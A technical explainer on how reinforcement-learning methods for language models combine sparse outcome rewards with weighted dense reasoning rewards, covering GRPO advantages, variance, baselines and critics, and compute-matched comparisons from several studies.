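# Weighting dense chain-of-thought rewards against sparse returns in reinforcement learning for language models

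## Sparse returns, dense reasoning rewards and how they are added

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its designer can score both the result, such as a won game or a correct answer, and the written reasoning. Some training methods add the two scores after multiplying the reasoning score by a number that sets how much it counts. This number is the dense weight, written ω here. Setting ω takes some care because a model can get better at reasoning without getting better at winning, or the reverse.

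### One turn of a game

Suppose a language model is playing tic-tac-toe. On each turn, it reads the game so far, writes a paragraph or two about what the opponent is probably planning, and then names a square. It gets no feedback on individual moves. After the last move, it receives a single reward, say 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

An *episode* is the whole game. A *turn* is one stretch of reasoning plus the move that follows, and the reasoning text is the *chain of thought*. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the model's choices token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. For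 games, it is often easier to treat a whole turn as one action. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) splits each turn into the reasoning and the move, and only the move enters the game record that both players share.

The *return* from a turn is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode, sometimes with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. In tic-tac-toe without a discount, every turn of a won game has a return of 1, whether it was clever or careless. The designer wants to raise the *true objective*, which is the expected final result of a game, here the win rate.

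A *sparse* reward comes rarely, usually once at the end, while a *dense* reward comes at many points along the way, for example as a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning in each turn.

### From rewards to an update

Policy-gradient methods turn these numbers into changes in the model's parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update direction:

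ĝ = average over the batch of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to output a in situation s. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make this output more probable. The *advantage* A is how much better the output did than some reference level. A positive advantage raises the output's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size of A determines how strong the push is.

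The reference level is called the *baseline*. Without one, training on a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss would reinforce every turn of every win equally and never directly discourage any turn. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update, provided the baseline does not depend on the output being evaluated. This is because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so if every possible output earned the same reward, the updates would cancel exactly on average. A baseline close to the expected return for that situation also makes the updates vary less from one batch to the next.

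Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, known as PPO, normally gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. For language models the critic is typically about as big as the policy, which makes it expensive. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek got rid of it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each output's reward r with the rest of its group:

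A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers one problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the group size as the divisor in the standard deviation, as in the formula in *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by one less than the group size gives 1.5 and −0.5. With two right answers out of four, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

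Two safeguards often go with this. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from what it was when the model produced that output. The KL penalty (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) subtracts more from the objective as the policy drifts further from a reference model, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward by producing gibberish.

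Standard GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when a solution sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last step, GRPO penalizes the correct steps too. In a game, the penalty covers a whole series of turns, including both the reasoning and the move in each turn.

### The weighted sum

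Now let someone score the reasoning in the same four answers, and let the scores come out at 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The best reasoning belongs to the second answer, which is wrong. Putting the scores through the GRPO formula (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.212) gives reasoning advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The combined advantage is

A = A_return + ω × A_reasoning

which is the form that He and colleagues use for their game-playing models. For the four answers it works out as follows.

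| Answer | Result | Reasoning score | A at ω = 0 | A at ω = 0.5 | A at ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Second | wrong | 0.9 | −0.58 | 0.13 | 2.25 |
| Third | wrong | 0.3 | −0.58 | −1.28 | −3.41 |
| Fourth | wrong | 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

At ω = 0, the reasoning score has no effect, so training treats the three wrong answers identically. When ω is above about 0.41, training reinforces the second answer even though it is wrong. Above about 1.63, training reinforces it more strongly than the right answer.

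Whether that is a problem depends on what the 0.9 measures. The second answer may contain a sound argument with an arithmetic slip in the last line, in which case reinforcing it will help on the next problem. Or the scorer may just give confident prose high scores, and the combined reward would be the same.

Other papers use different symbols for this weight and add the dense reward at different points. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call the weight λ and add the reasoning reward to the accuracy reward before computing any advantage. In one of their studies, Singh and colleagues call it α and add the dense term token by token, so credit can vary within a single answer. Tao and colleagues put one weight on the outcome and another on the turn-level credit, so the ratio of the two corresponds to ω. A weight of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in any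 two of these methods, because its effect depends on how each method scales the two terms before adding them.

### Noisy and unbiased, steady and biased

He et al. justify adding the returns and the reasoning scores as a trade-off between bias and variance, calling the returns unbiased and the reasoning scores low-variance. *Bias* here is a systematic gap between the direction training follows and the direction that raises the true objective. *Variance* is the random scatter of the training signal between batches of samples.

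Each game's return is a sample of the true objective, so the update, averaged over enough games, points towards a higher win rate. But a single game is poor evidence about a single turn. The model may make a terrible move and still win because the opponent then blunders, or it may play a good second move and lose because of a mistake on its fourth.

A reasoning score is available immediately and does not depend on how the rest of the game goes. The trainer can also have the model write several turns from the same position and compare them, which removes the luck of having reached a good or bad position. The score should therefore vary less than the return. But it measures the text, so it will be biased if the scorer prefers thorough analysis to analysis that wins games. More games reduce the noise in the return but do not correct this bias.

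The plain return is strictly unbiased when its baseline is independent of the output being judged, but GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which includes that output. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as the group grows, GRPO's update approaches the true policy-gradient direction, up to a positive scale factor, with a remaining error of order 1/G for a group of G outputs. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds another bias. Groups with all-right or all-wrong answers produce no update, so the algorithm learns only from mixed groups, where the error in the estimated advantage depends on how hard the prompt is. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. Both problems are errors in estimating the right quantity, whereas a reasoning score can be the wrong quantity even if it is estimated perfectly.

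A steadier training signal is not guaranteed either. Kim and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge can add its own noise to the signal, and a large ω would multiply that noise too.

### Where dense signals come from

Published methods get their dense signals from several sources. One is a *process reward model*, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that some training labels for these models mark whether a step is itself correct, while others give the likelihood that the solution will reach a right answer from that step.

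One can estimate that second quantity without a trained scorer by stopping a solution partway, letting the policy finish it several times, and counting how often it gets the answer right. Singh and colleagues do this at five points in each solution and credit each segment with the change in success rate from its start to its end.

A general language model can also act as a judge. In He and colleagues' game experiments, the judge compares what a player wrote about its opponent's intentions and next move with what the opponent wrote and did.

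When the correct answer is known, the probability a model assigns to it can serve as the reward signal. Tao and colleagues train models that search for information over many steps. After each step, they measure the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the known answer, given the transcript so far. A search that finds the key document raises that probability and receives credit. They measure progress as a fraction of the remaining gap, so halving the gap receives the same credit early or late in the search.

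Kim and colleagues first teach their chess models to write reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can extract individual claims (this move captures a pawn, Black wins from here 87% of the time) and check them against the chess engine Stockfish. The dense reward in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) grades only the move, not the reasoning text. It comes from a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, which estimates the chance of winning after the model's chosen move. The reward is dense because a second-best move still earns partial credit, whereas the sparse alternative gives credit only for the best move. The study used the two rewards separately, with weights of 1 and 0.

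Some of these signals are more closely tied to the true objective than others. Sampled continuations, the likelihood of the known answer and an engine's win estimate all estimate how close the model is to succeeding, and they mislead when that estimate is wrong. A judge or a step-correctness label grades the text, which can deserve a high grade even when the model loses the game.

### Early comparisons of process and outcome feedback

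The comparison between scoring results and scoring steps goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar for outcome and process feedback, at 23.5% and 22.3% without reward models and 16.6% and 14.8% with them. Reasoning errors differed more. Among solutions that reached the right answer, models that learned only from final-answer correctness made a reasoning mistake in at least 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

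In the same 2022 study, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed more closely with human labels of individual steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Reinforcement learning against that model, starting from a policy already trained to imitate human solutions, reduced the reasoning error to 3.4%, about as low as any result in the study. So the distinction between outcome and process feedback was already unclear in 2022, at least on easy mathematics.

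Their reinforcement learning procedure also differed from the one above. They used expert iteration, which samples many candidates (96 in this case), keeps those that pass a filter or score best, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. Expert iteration computes no advantages, so there is nothing to weight.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made the strongest early case for process feedback. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, covering 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and trained a process reward model on them. Using this model to select the best of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the process reward model selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%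 for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

This was a test of selection. The generator, the model that wrote the solutions, stayed fixed, and Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning. A reward model that selects among samples from a fixed generator only has to handle the mistakes that generator makes. In training, the generator shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including solutions it scores highly by mistake. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that process reward models are often better for selecting among multi-step solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can beat them.

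*DeepSeekMath* used process rewards in a second version of GRPO. A process reward model scored every step of every output in the group. The algorithm then normalised all those scores together and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that token to the end of the output. The step scores replaced the outcome reward, so there was no weight ω to set.

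## Why a reward at the end gives a noisy training signal

Take a game of T turns that pays 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and let p be the policy's win rate. With p as the baseline, the update from one game is

(R − p) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

where R is the result and u_t, short for ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), is the direction that makes the output of turn t more probable. A win multiplies every u_t by 1 − p and a loss multiplies every one by −p. A blunder in a won game therefore gets the same credit as the move that won it.

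The variance of R is p(1 − p). At every turn the direction u_t averages to zero, whatever happened earlier, so the directions are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each turn contributes about the same variance v, then

variance of the update ≈ p(1 − p) × T × v

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this argument in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* to explain why policy gradients struggle with long episodes. It assumes that the result depends only weakly on any single action, so R is nearly independent of the directions it multiplies. They take this to be true of any hard problem. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) repeats the argument for language-model agents and also assumes weak correlations.

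At p = 0.5, a 20-turn game gives a variance of 0.25 × 20 × v = 5v, against 0.25v for a single turn. The factor p(1 − p) falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.05, but hard games don't become easy to learn from, because the useful part of the update shrinks too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which roughly cancels p(1 − p), but the variance still grows with the number of turns, T.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower with 100 turns than with one. That factor fits if noise means variance, but if noise means standard deviation, as it usually does, the factor is 10.

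### One decisive move in twenty

Now suppose the game lasts 20 turns and only the model's move on the eighth turn affects its chance of winning. The model wins 60% of games when that move is good and 40% when it is bad. It makes each kind of move half the time, and the rest of the variation in results comes from the opponent's play.

On the other 19 turns, the chance of winning is the same whichever option is chosen, so the pushes average to zero over many games but still add variance to each game's update. Applying R − p only to the eighth turn keeps the expected update the same and cuts the variance from about 5v to about 0.25v, a factor of twenty. Variance falls in proportion to the number of games averaged, so 1,000 games with correct credit give about as steady an update as 20,000 without it.

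Even then, the credit for the eighth turn is noisy. The good move's true advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but R − p is always 0.5 or −0.5. An exact estimate of the advantage would remove that noise too.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, work out the general case by comparing one credit for the whole game with a separate, exact advantage for each turn. They show that per-turn advantages improve the signal-to-noise ratio, and that the gain grows as one over the square root of the share of decisive turns. If one turn in 20 is decisive, the gain is √20, or about 4.5, which corresponds to the same twentyfold change in variance.

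In an experiment with a small transformer in an artificial maze of doors, per-turn credit had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of whole-game credit when one turn in 51 was decisive, and 2.3 times when every turn was decisive. The effect on training was much smaller. With one decisive turn in 51, whole-game credit needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as per-turn credit to reach an average reward of 0.9. When every turn was decisive, the two needed about the same number. The training runs estimated per-turn credit from sampled continuations, so it was not exact.

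Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on real language-model agents, and they treat their formula as an upper limit. Routine turns add little noise when the policy gives nearly all its probability to one action, and errors in the per-turn credit add some of the noise back.

### Baselines, critics and generalized advantage estimation

A dense reasoning reward is only one way to reduce this noise, and some of the others leave the expected update unchanged.

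The simplest way to reduce the noise is a better baseline. GRPO uses the group's mean reward, which introduces a mild bias. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that, before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage for a group of G outputs is exactly (G − 1)/G times the unbiased advantage, which is computed by leaving the output being scored out of the mean. For a group of eight, the update is 7/8 of its proper size and points the same way. A group mean adjusts for how hard the prompt is, but it still gives every turn the same credit.

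A critic can do better because it predicts the return, V(s_t), at every turn. The credit for turn t becomes R − V(s_t), so a win from a position the critic rates at 0.9 gets a credit of only 0.1. The prediction depends only on what came before the turn, so even a badly wrong critic leaves the expected update unchanged, though it can make the update noisier.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared the two baselines on a 4-billion-parameter model. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, fell slightly short of it on predicting program inputs and outputs, and did worse on Sudoku, where rating a half-filled grid means working out much of the solution. When they showed the solved grid to the critic but not the policy, training worked better than with either the ordinary critic or the group mean. The solved grid doesn't depend on the policy's choices, so showing it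 to the critic reduces noise without adding bias. Adding a reasoning score to the reward, however, may add bias.

R − V(s_t) still includes the luck of every later turn. To remove it, an algorithm can replace the final result with the critic's next prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is any reward received at turn t, and γ is the discount factor. If a move raises the predicted chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, it gets 0.3 of credit whether or not the model goes on to win. This credit is much steadier than a reward at the end, but it is wrong if the 0.8 prediction is wrong.

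*Generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE, moves between these two extremes. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model wins a three-turn game in which the critic's predictions were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, with no discount. The three values of δ are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. The first turn's advantage is 0.3 at λ = 0, 0.325 at λ = 0.5, and 0.5 at λ = 1, where the sum reduces to R − V(s₁).

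When γ is 1, setting λ to 1 gives an unbiased update regardless of the critic's quality. Lowering λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate, but lowering γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic, because it gives less weight to delayed effects. In a game where the only reward comes at the end, this reduces the weight of the early moves most.

The 2015 paper treats bias as the more serious problem, because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. But a little bias can be worthwhile. On the reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ at about 0.99989 than with λ = 1. At that value, the final result keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response, whereas with a λ of 0.95 it would keep less than 1% just 100 tokens from the end.

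An algorithm can also avoid the critic's bias by sampling many continuations from each position, but this soon takes a lot of computation. In *The Variance of Thought*, Li (2026) analyses a chain of decisions that must all be right for the model to succeed. If each is right 80% of the time and ten remain after the current one, the algorithm needs roughly 200 continuations to reduce the noise in a correct choice's estimated advantage to the size of the advantage itself. With twenty remaining, it needs about 2,100.

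### Groups that teach nothing

All of these methods need results that vary, and a GRPO group whose rewards are all equal teaches nothing. For a reward of 0 or 1 and G independent samples, the probability of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all the samples succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail. For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the second term is 0.95⁸ = 0.663 and the first is negligible, so about 66% of groups give no training signal. For p = 0.5, the two terms add up to 0.008, so under 1% of groups give no signal. *ThinkPrior* (2026) reports the matching shares of useful groups, 33.7% for p = 0.05 and 99.2% for p = 0.5.

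| Success rate p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time gives no training signal as often as one that it solves 5% of the time. The missing signal matters less for the easier prompt, because the model has little left to learn there. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-failed group as the central case, because the policy has produced no success for outcome rewards to reinforce.

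Groups with both correct and incorrect answers also differ in how much they contribute to training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a prompt's update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average directions of its correct and incorrect answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when one is.

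Mixed groups, which do provide a training signal, also give too little credit on average to correct answers on hard prompts, because of a bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* identifies. A mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125, even if the true success rate is 0.05. A lone success therefore gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.95, before division by the standard deviation.

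### Noisy credit and missing successes

A dense signal might help when credit is noisy or when the policy never samples a success. Noisy credit still gives the right update on average, so averaging over more games gets closer to it. But if the policy never samples a success, more games add almost nothing until one succeeds. Li gives a limit on how often the policy can sample improvements. If it succeeds 1% of the time from some position, then choices that raise its chance of success by 50 percentage points or more can make up at most 2% of what it samples there.

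The remedy for noisy credit is to score each turn separately. When successes are missing, one score at the end may be enough if it ranks better failures above worse ones.

Two studies from 2026 compare sparse and dense rewards directly. In both, the dense reward is partial credit for a finished response, so they say more about missing successes than about locating a decisive turn. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained one model on a single problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and others to produce an exact film quotation. For the quotation, the dense reward measured how few character edits separated the output from the target. For the mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter judge looked for five milestones in the solution, worth 0.6 in total, while a correct final answer earned 1. These are the success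 rates for models that had no prior training on the target:

| Task | Model | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made a large difference on the AIME problem and for Qwen3-1.7B, where successes were rare but not absent. It did not help Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training. The starting success rate doesn't fully explain the results, because the sparse reward worked almost perfectly on the quotation from a rate of 3.5% but stalled on the AIME problem from 3.9%.

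The AIME result is also a best case for dense rewards. Clay and colleagues tested the model on the same problem they had written the milestones for, so the jump to 92.2% does not show that the model got better at mathematics in general. In another run, they first trained the model away from the correct answer until its success rate was 0%. The dense reward then rose during training to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer could receive, but the success rate stayed at 0%.

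In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from documents averaging 49,000 tokens and trained models to put the shuffled paragraphs back in order. The sparse reward gave credit only for a perfect order. The dense reward also gave credit for the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the answer used each paragraph exactly once. With eight paragraphs, a random order is perfect once in 40,320 tries, but on average it puts one of the eight in the right place.

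With the dense reward, the average score on RULER, a separate test of long-context skills, rose from 58.8 to 67.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 68.9 to 72.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The sparse reward did about as well on the LLaMA model and much worse on the Qwen model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare positive rewards made training unstable, but they did not test this, and it does not explain why the LLaMA model was unaffected. The sparse reward may have worked at all partly because training started with two missing paragraphs, where a random order is right half the time.

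## Whether dense rewards still speed up learning when their cost is counted

A dense reward can improve every update and still slow training down, because computing it takes time and often requires generating extra text. The result of a comparison therefore depends on whether the two methods are given the same number of updates, generated tokens (including those used only for scoring), or GPU-hours (the processor time of the whole training run). If a dense reward halves the number of updates needed but makes each one take three times as long, training takes 50% longer even though the model learns more per update.

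Singh and colleagues compared a dense reward with plain GRPO, which rewards only the final answer. The dense reward was ahead per update but well behind per token and per GPU-hour.

### Scoring a solution by finishing it several times

Their main dense reward, which they call a Monte-Carlo reward, is based on sampled continuations. Five fixed cuts divide each solution into six segments, and the policy finishes the solution k times from each cut. Each segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end.

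Suppose k is 4 and the original solution ends in a wrong answer. At the five cuts, in order, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0 of the four continuations succeed, so the estimated chances of success are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method fixes the chance before the first segment at 0.5, and the chance after the last segment is 0 because the answer is wrong. The six credits are then 0, 0.25, 0, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, so the fourth segment gets most of the blame. This is the same calculation as the critic's δ, with sampled success rates in place of the critic's predictions.

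In the equal-compute runs, Singh and colleagues added this credit to the GRPO advantage with a dense weight of 1. Every segment of a wrong solution still receives the penalty for the wrong answer, but the fourth now receives a larger one.

Most of the generated tokens go into continuations, which the trainer scores and then discards. With k = 4, each solution needs 20 continuations. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average about half as long as a full solution, so the 20 together contain as many tokens as ten solutions. Continuations therefore make up 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured.

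### Ahead per update, behind per token and per hour

Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs in total on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but used dense rewards only with the four Qwen models. They preregistered each study, writing down its hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. Most of the problems had numeric answers and came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among eight sampled solutions to each of 200 test problems. For each random seed, the compared methods trained on prompts from the same stream.

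On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward with k = 4 was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind after the same training time. The equal-token comparison gave each method 12.25 million tokens, enough for 50 updates with the dense reward and 584 without it. Singh and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, while the other two were exploratory.

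They then repeated the experiment on twelve new seeds and added versions with fewer continuations. The differences below are in percentage points, relative to plain GRPO.

| | Plain GRPO | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent on continuations | none | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Updates within the token budget | 599 | 163 | 92 | 50 |
| Training hours to use the budget | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
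| Accuracy at the end of the budget | 41.2% | 34.3% | 29.9% | 26.3% |
| Difference at equal updates | – | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Difference at equal tokens | – | −6.8 | −11.2 | −14.9 |
| Difference at equal training time | – | −2.2 | −5.1 | −7.8 |

The deficit is smaller in hours than in tokens because each continuation token takes relatively little time. The software generates continuations in large batches, and the trainer never computes gradients for them. Plain GRPO spent 61% of its time on the updates themselves. With k = 4, an update used nearly twelve times as many tokens as a plain one but took about four times as long. Even so, plain GRPO could make about 190 updates in the time that training with the dense reward took to make 50.

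Reducing k from 4 to 1 saved a lot of computation and barely reduced the quality of the updates. Random variation among the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the mean squared size of the k = 4 update, so more precise credit could improve the updates only slightly, and the extra updates that the saved computation allowed helped more.

The 14.3-point deficit probably overstates how badly this reward does in general. Those runs limited solutions to 380 tokens, which cut off almost three quarters of them at the start, so the model also had to learn to finish within the limit. By the end of the budget, the limit still cut off 67% of solutions with the k = 4 reward, compared with 22% under plain GRPO. With a limit of 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% at the start, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

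It didn't disappear in any of the other settings, though. It was 8 to 10 points on the three Qwen3 models, also with 768 tokens, and 9.8 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Each of these four results comes from three seeds. Singh and colleagues also did not tune the learning rate separately for each method, and a run that makes only 50 updates might do better with larger ones.

### Critics, reused samples and equal training time

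A learned critic removes the need for continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the policy's internal activations to predict the chance of success at each cut, and refitted it at every iteration on earlier solutions. They used the predictions in two ways. One credited each segment with the change in predicted success, and the other subtracted the prediction from the final reward as a baseline.

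Over 24 seeds and with equal tokens, the first version ended 0.4 points behind plain GRPO, a difference that could be chance. The second ended 0.7 points ahead, but that lead appeared only at the final evaluation. Computing and fitting the critic added 23 to 24% to the training time. At equal training time, the first version was 1.2 points behind plain GRPO and the second was 0.7 points behind.

Another way to reduce the tokens needed for training is to reuse each batch for more updates. In a small pilot with three seeds, the trainer took four clipped optimizer steps on each batch instead of one. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy with the k = 4 reward from 26.0% to 33.7% but lowered plain GRPO's from 40.8% to 34.9%. Reuse seems to help most when a batch takes many tokens to produce, but even with reuse, the dense reward's accuracy remained below that of plain GRPO with one step per batch.

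All of these equal-time comparisons stop when the faster run has used up its token budget, which might be before a dense reward's benefit appears. Another preregistered study therefore tested four dense-reward variants with a longer training time, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 768-token limit and eight seeds. Each variant trained for as long as plain GRPO needed to use up its own token budget, about 1.29 hours. In that time, plain GRPO's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 46.7%.

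| Variant | Tokens generated, relative to plain GRPO | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 3.2 times | −3.3 (−4.3 to −2.4) |
| k = 1 | 2.0 times | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.5) |
| k = 4, segment credit only, four steps per batch | 2.4 times | −1.1 (−1.7 to −0.4) |
| k = 2, also training on the continuations | 0.82 times | −5.2 (−6.3 to −4.1) |

None of the four variants did better than plain GRPO. The result for k = 1 is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small gain and a loss of nearly three points. The k = 1 variant took about 25% more training time to reach the same average accuracy as plain GRPO. Accuracy for the variant that used segment credit alone rose fastest at first and then levelled off near 45%, so a comparison after half an hour would have shown a tie. Training on the continuations used every generated token, but updates then took 45 seconds per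 iteration, compared with 6 for plain GRPO.

Choosing prompts carefully was a better use of computation. In each iteration, Singh and colleagues predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate prompts and trained mostly on those closest to 50%, where GRPO groups are most likely to contain both right and wrong answers. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 1.7 points at equal tokens and 1.0 at equal training time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.8 and 0.5. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same problems. Doubling plain GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of prompt selection on both models that had gained, though on Qwen2.5-1.5B the rate then had to decay during training. A gain of a point or two from a dense reward may therefore be no larger than what better tuning of the baseline would give.

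### Can a gradient test replace a training run?

Training runs are expensive, so it would be useful to vet a dense reward on a few fixed batches first. One such test checks whether the reward's update points the same way as h, an estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy made from separate samples. For an update u, Singh and colleagues calculate

efficiency = (average of u · h)² / average of ‖u‖²

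The numerator grows when updates point towards higher accuracy, and the denominator grows when the updates are large or noisy. For a smooth objective, the ratio is proportional to the largest expected gain from a single step along u.

By this measure, the k = 4 reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token figures for k = 1, 2 and 4 were 0.45, 0.27 and 0.15, and the three rewards finished in the same order at equal tokens. Singh and colleagues had preregistered that order, but it was fairly easy to predict because the three rewards are almost equally efficient per update and differ mainly in how many tokens they use.

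The size of the effect is harder to predict. To turn efficiency into accuracy, Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward half as efficient per token would need twice as many tokens to reach any given accuracy. They call this a heuristic, and it was consistently too optimistic:

| Dense reward | Extrapolated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, accuracy at the end | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| k = 2, accuracy at the end | 31.9% | 29.9% |
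| k = 4, accuracy at the end | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| Critic, change in prediction, average lead | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Critic as baseline, average lead | 0.9 points | 0.0 points |

Averaged over training, the overestimate was between 0.8 and 1.8 points for all five rewards. An error of that size hardly matters when a reward is 15 points behind, but it is as large as the gains the test would have to detect. The test describes one ideally sized step from the initial policy, whereas training takes many steps of a fixed kind as the policy changes.

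A simpler version of the test compares only the directions of the parts of the dense update and of h that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same direction, and fell to about zero when the credits within each solution were randomly shuffled. But in a separate set of runs that varied the dense weight, small weights made no clear difference even at equal updates, and a large one reduced accuracy while the similarity stayed high.

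### Speed-ups reported elsewhere

Other researchers have found that sampled continuations do save time. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept PPO but replaced its critic with nine continuations sampled from each reasoning step. Their method reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 9 times fewer training steps for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer for a 7-billion one. Each training step was up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to two times slower for the larger, but the method still reached that accuracy 3.0 times faster for the smaller model and 1.51 times faster for the larger.

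The two studies have different baselines. PPO's critic doubles the GPU memory and adds computation to every update. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, for most of training, the critic was also little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their method therefore replaced an inaccurate source of credit that used extra memory and computation, whereas plain GRPO has no critic to replace. It did reach higher accuracy than GRPO from the same number of training solutions, but that number excludes the continuations, and they compared timing only with PPO.

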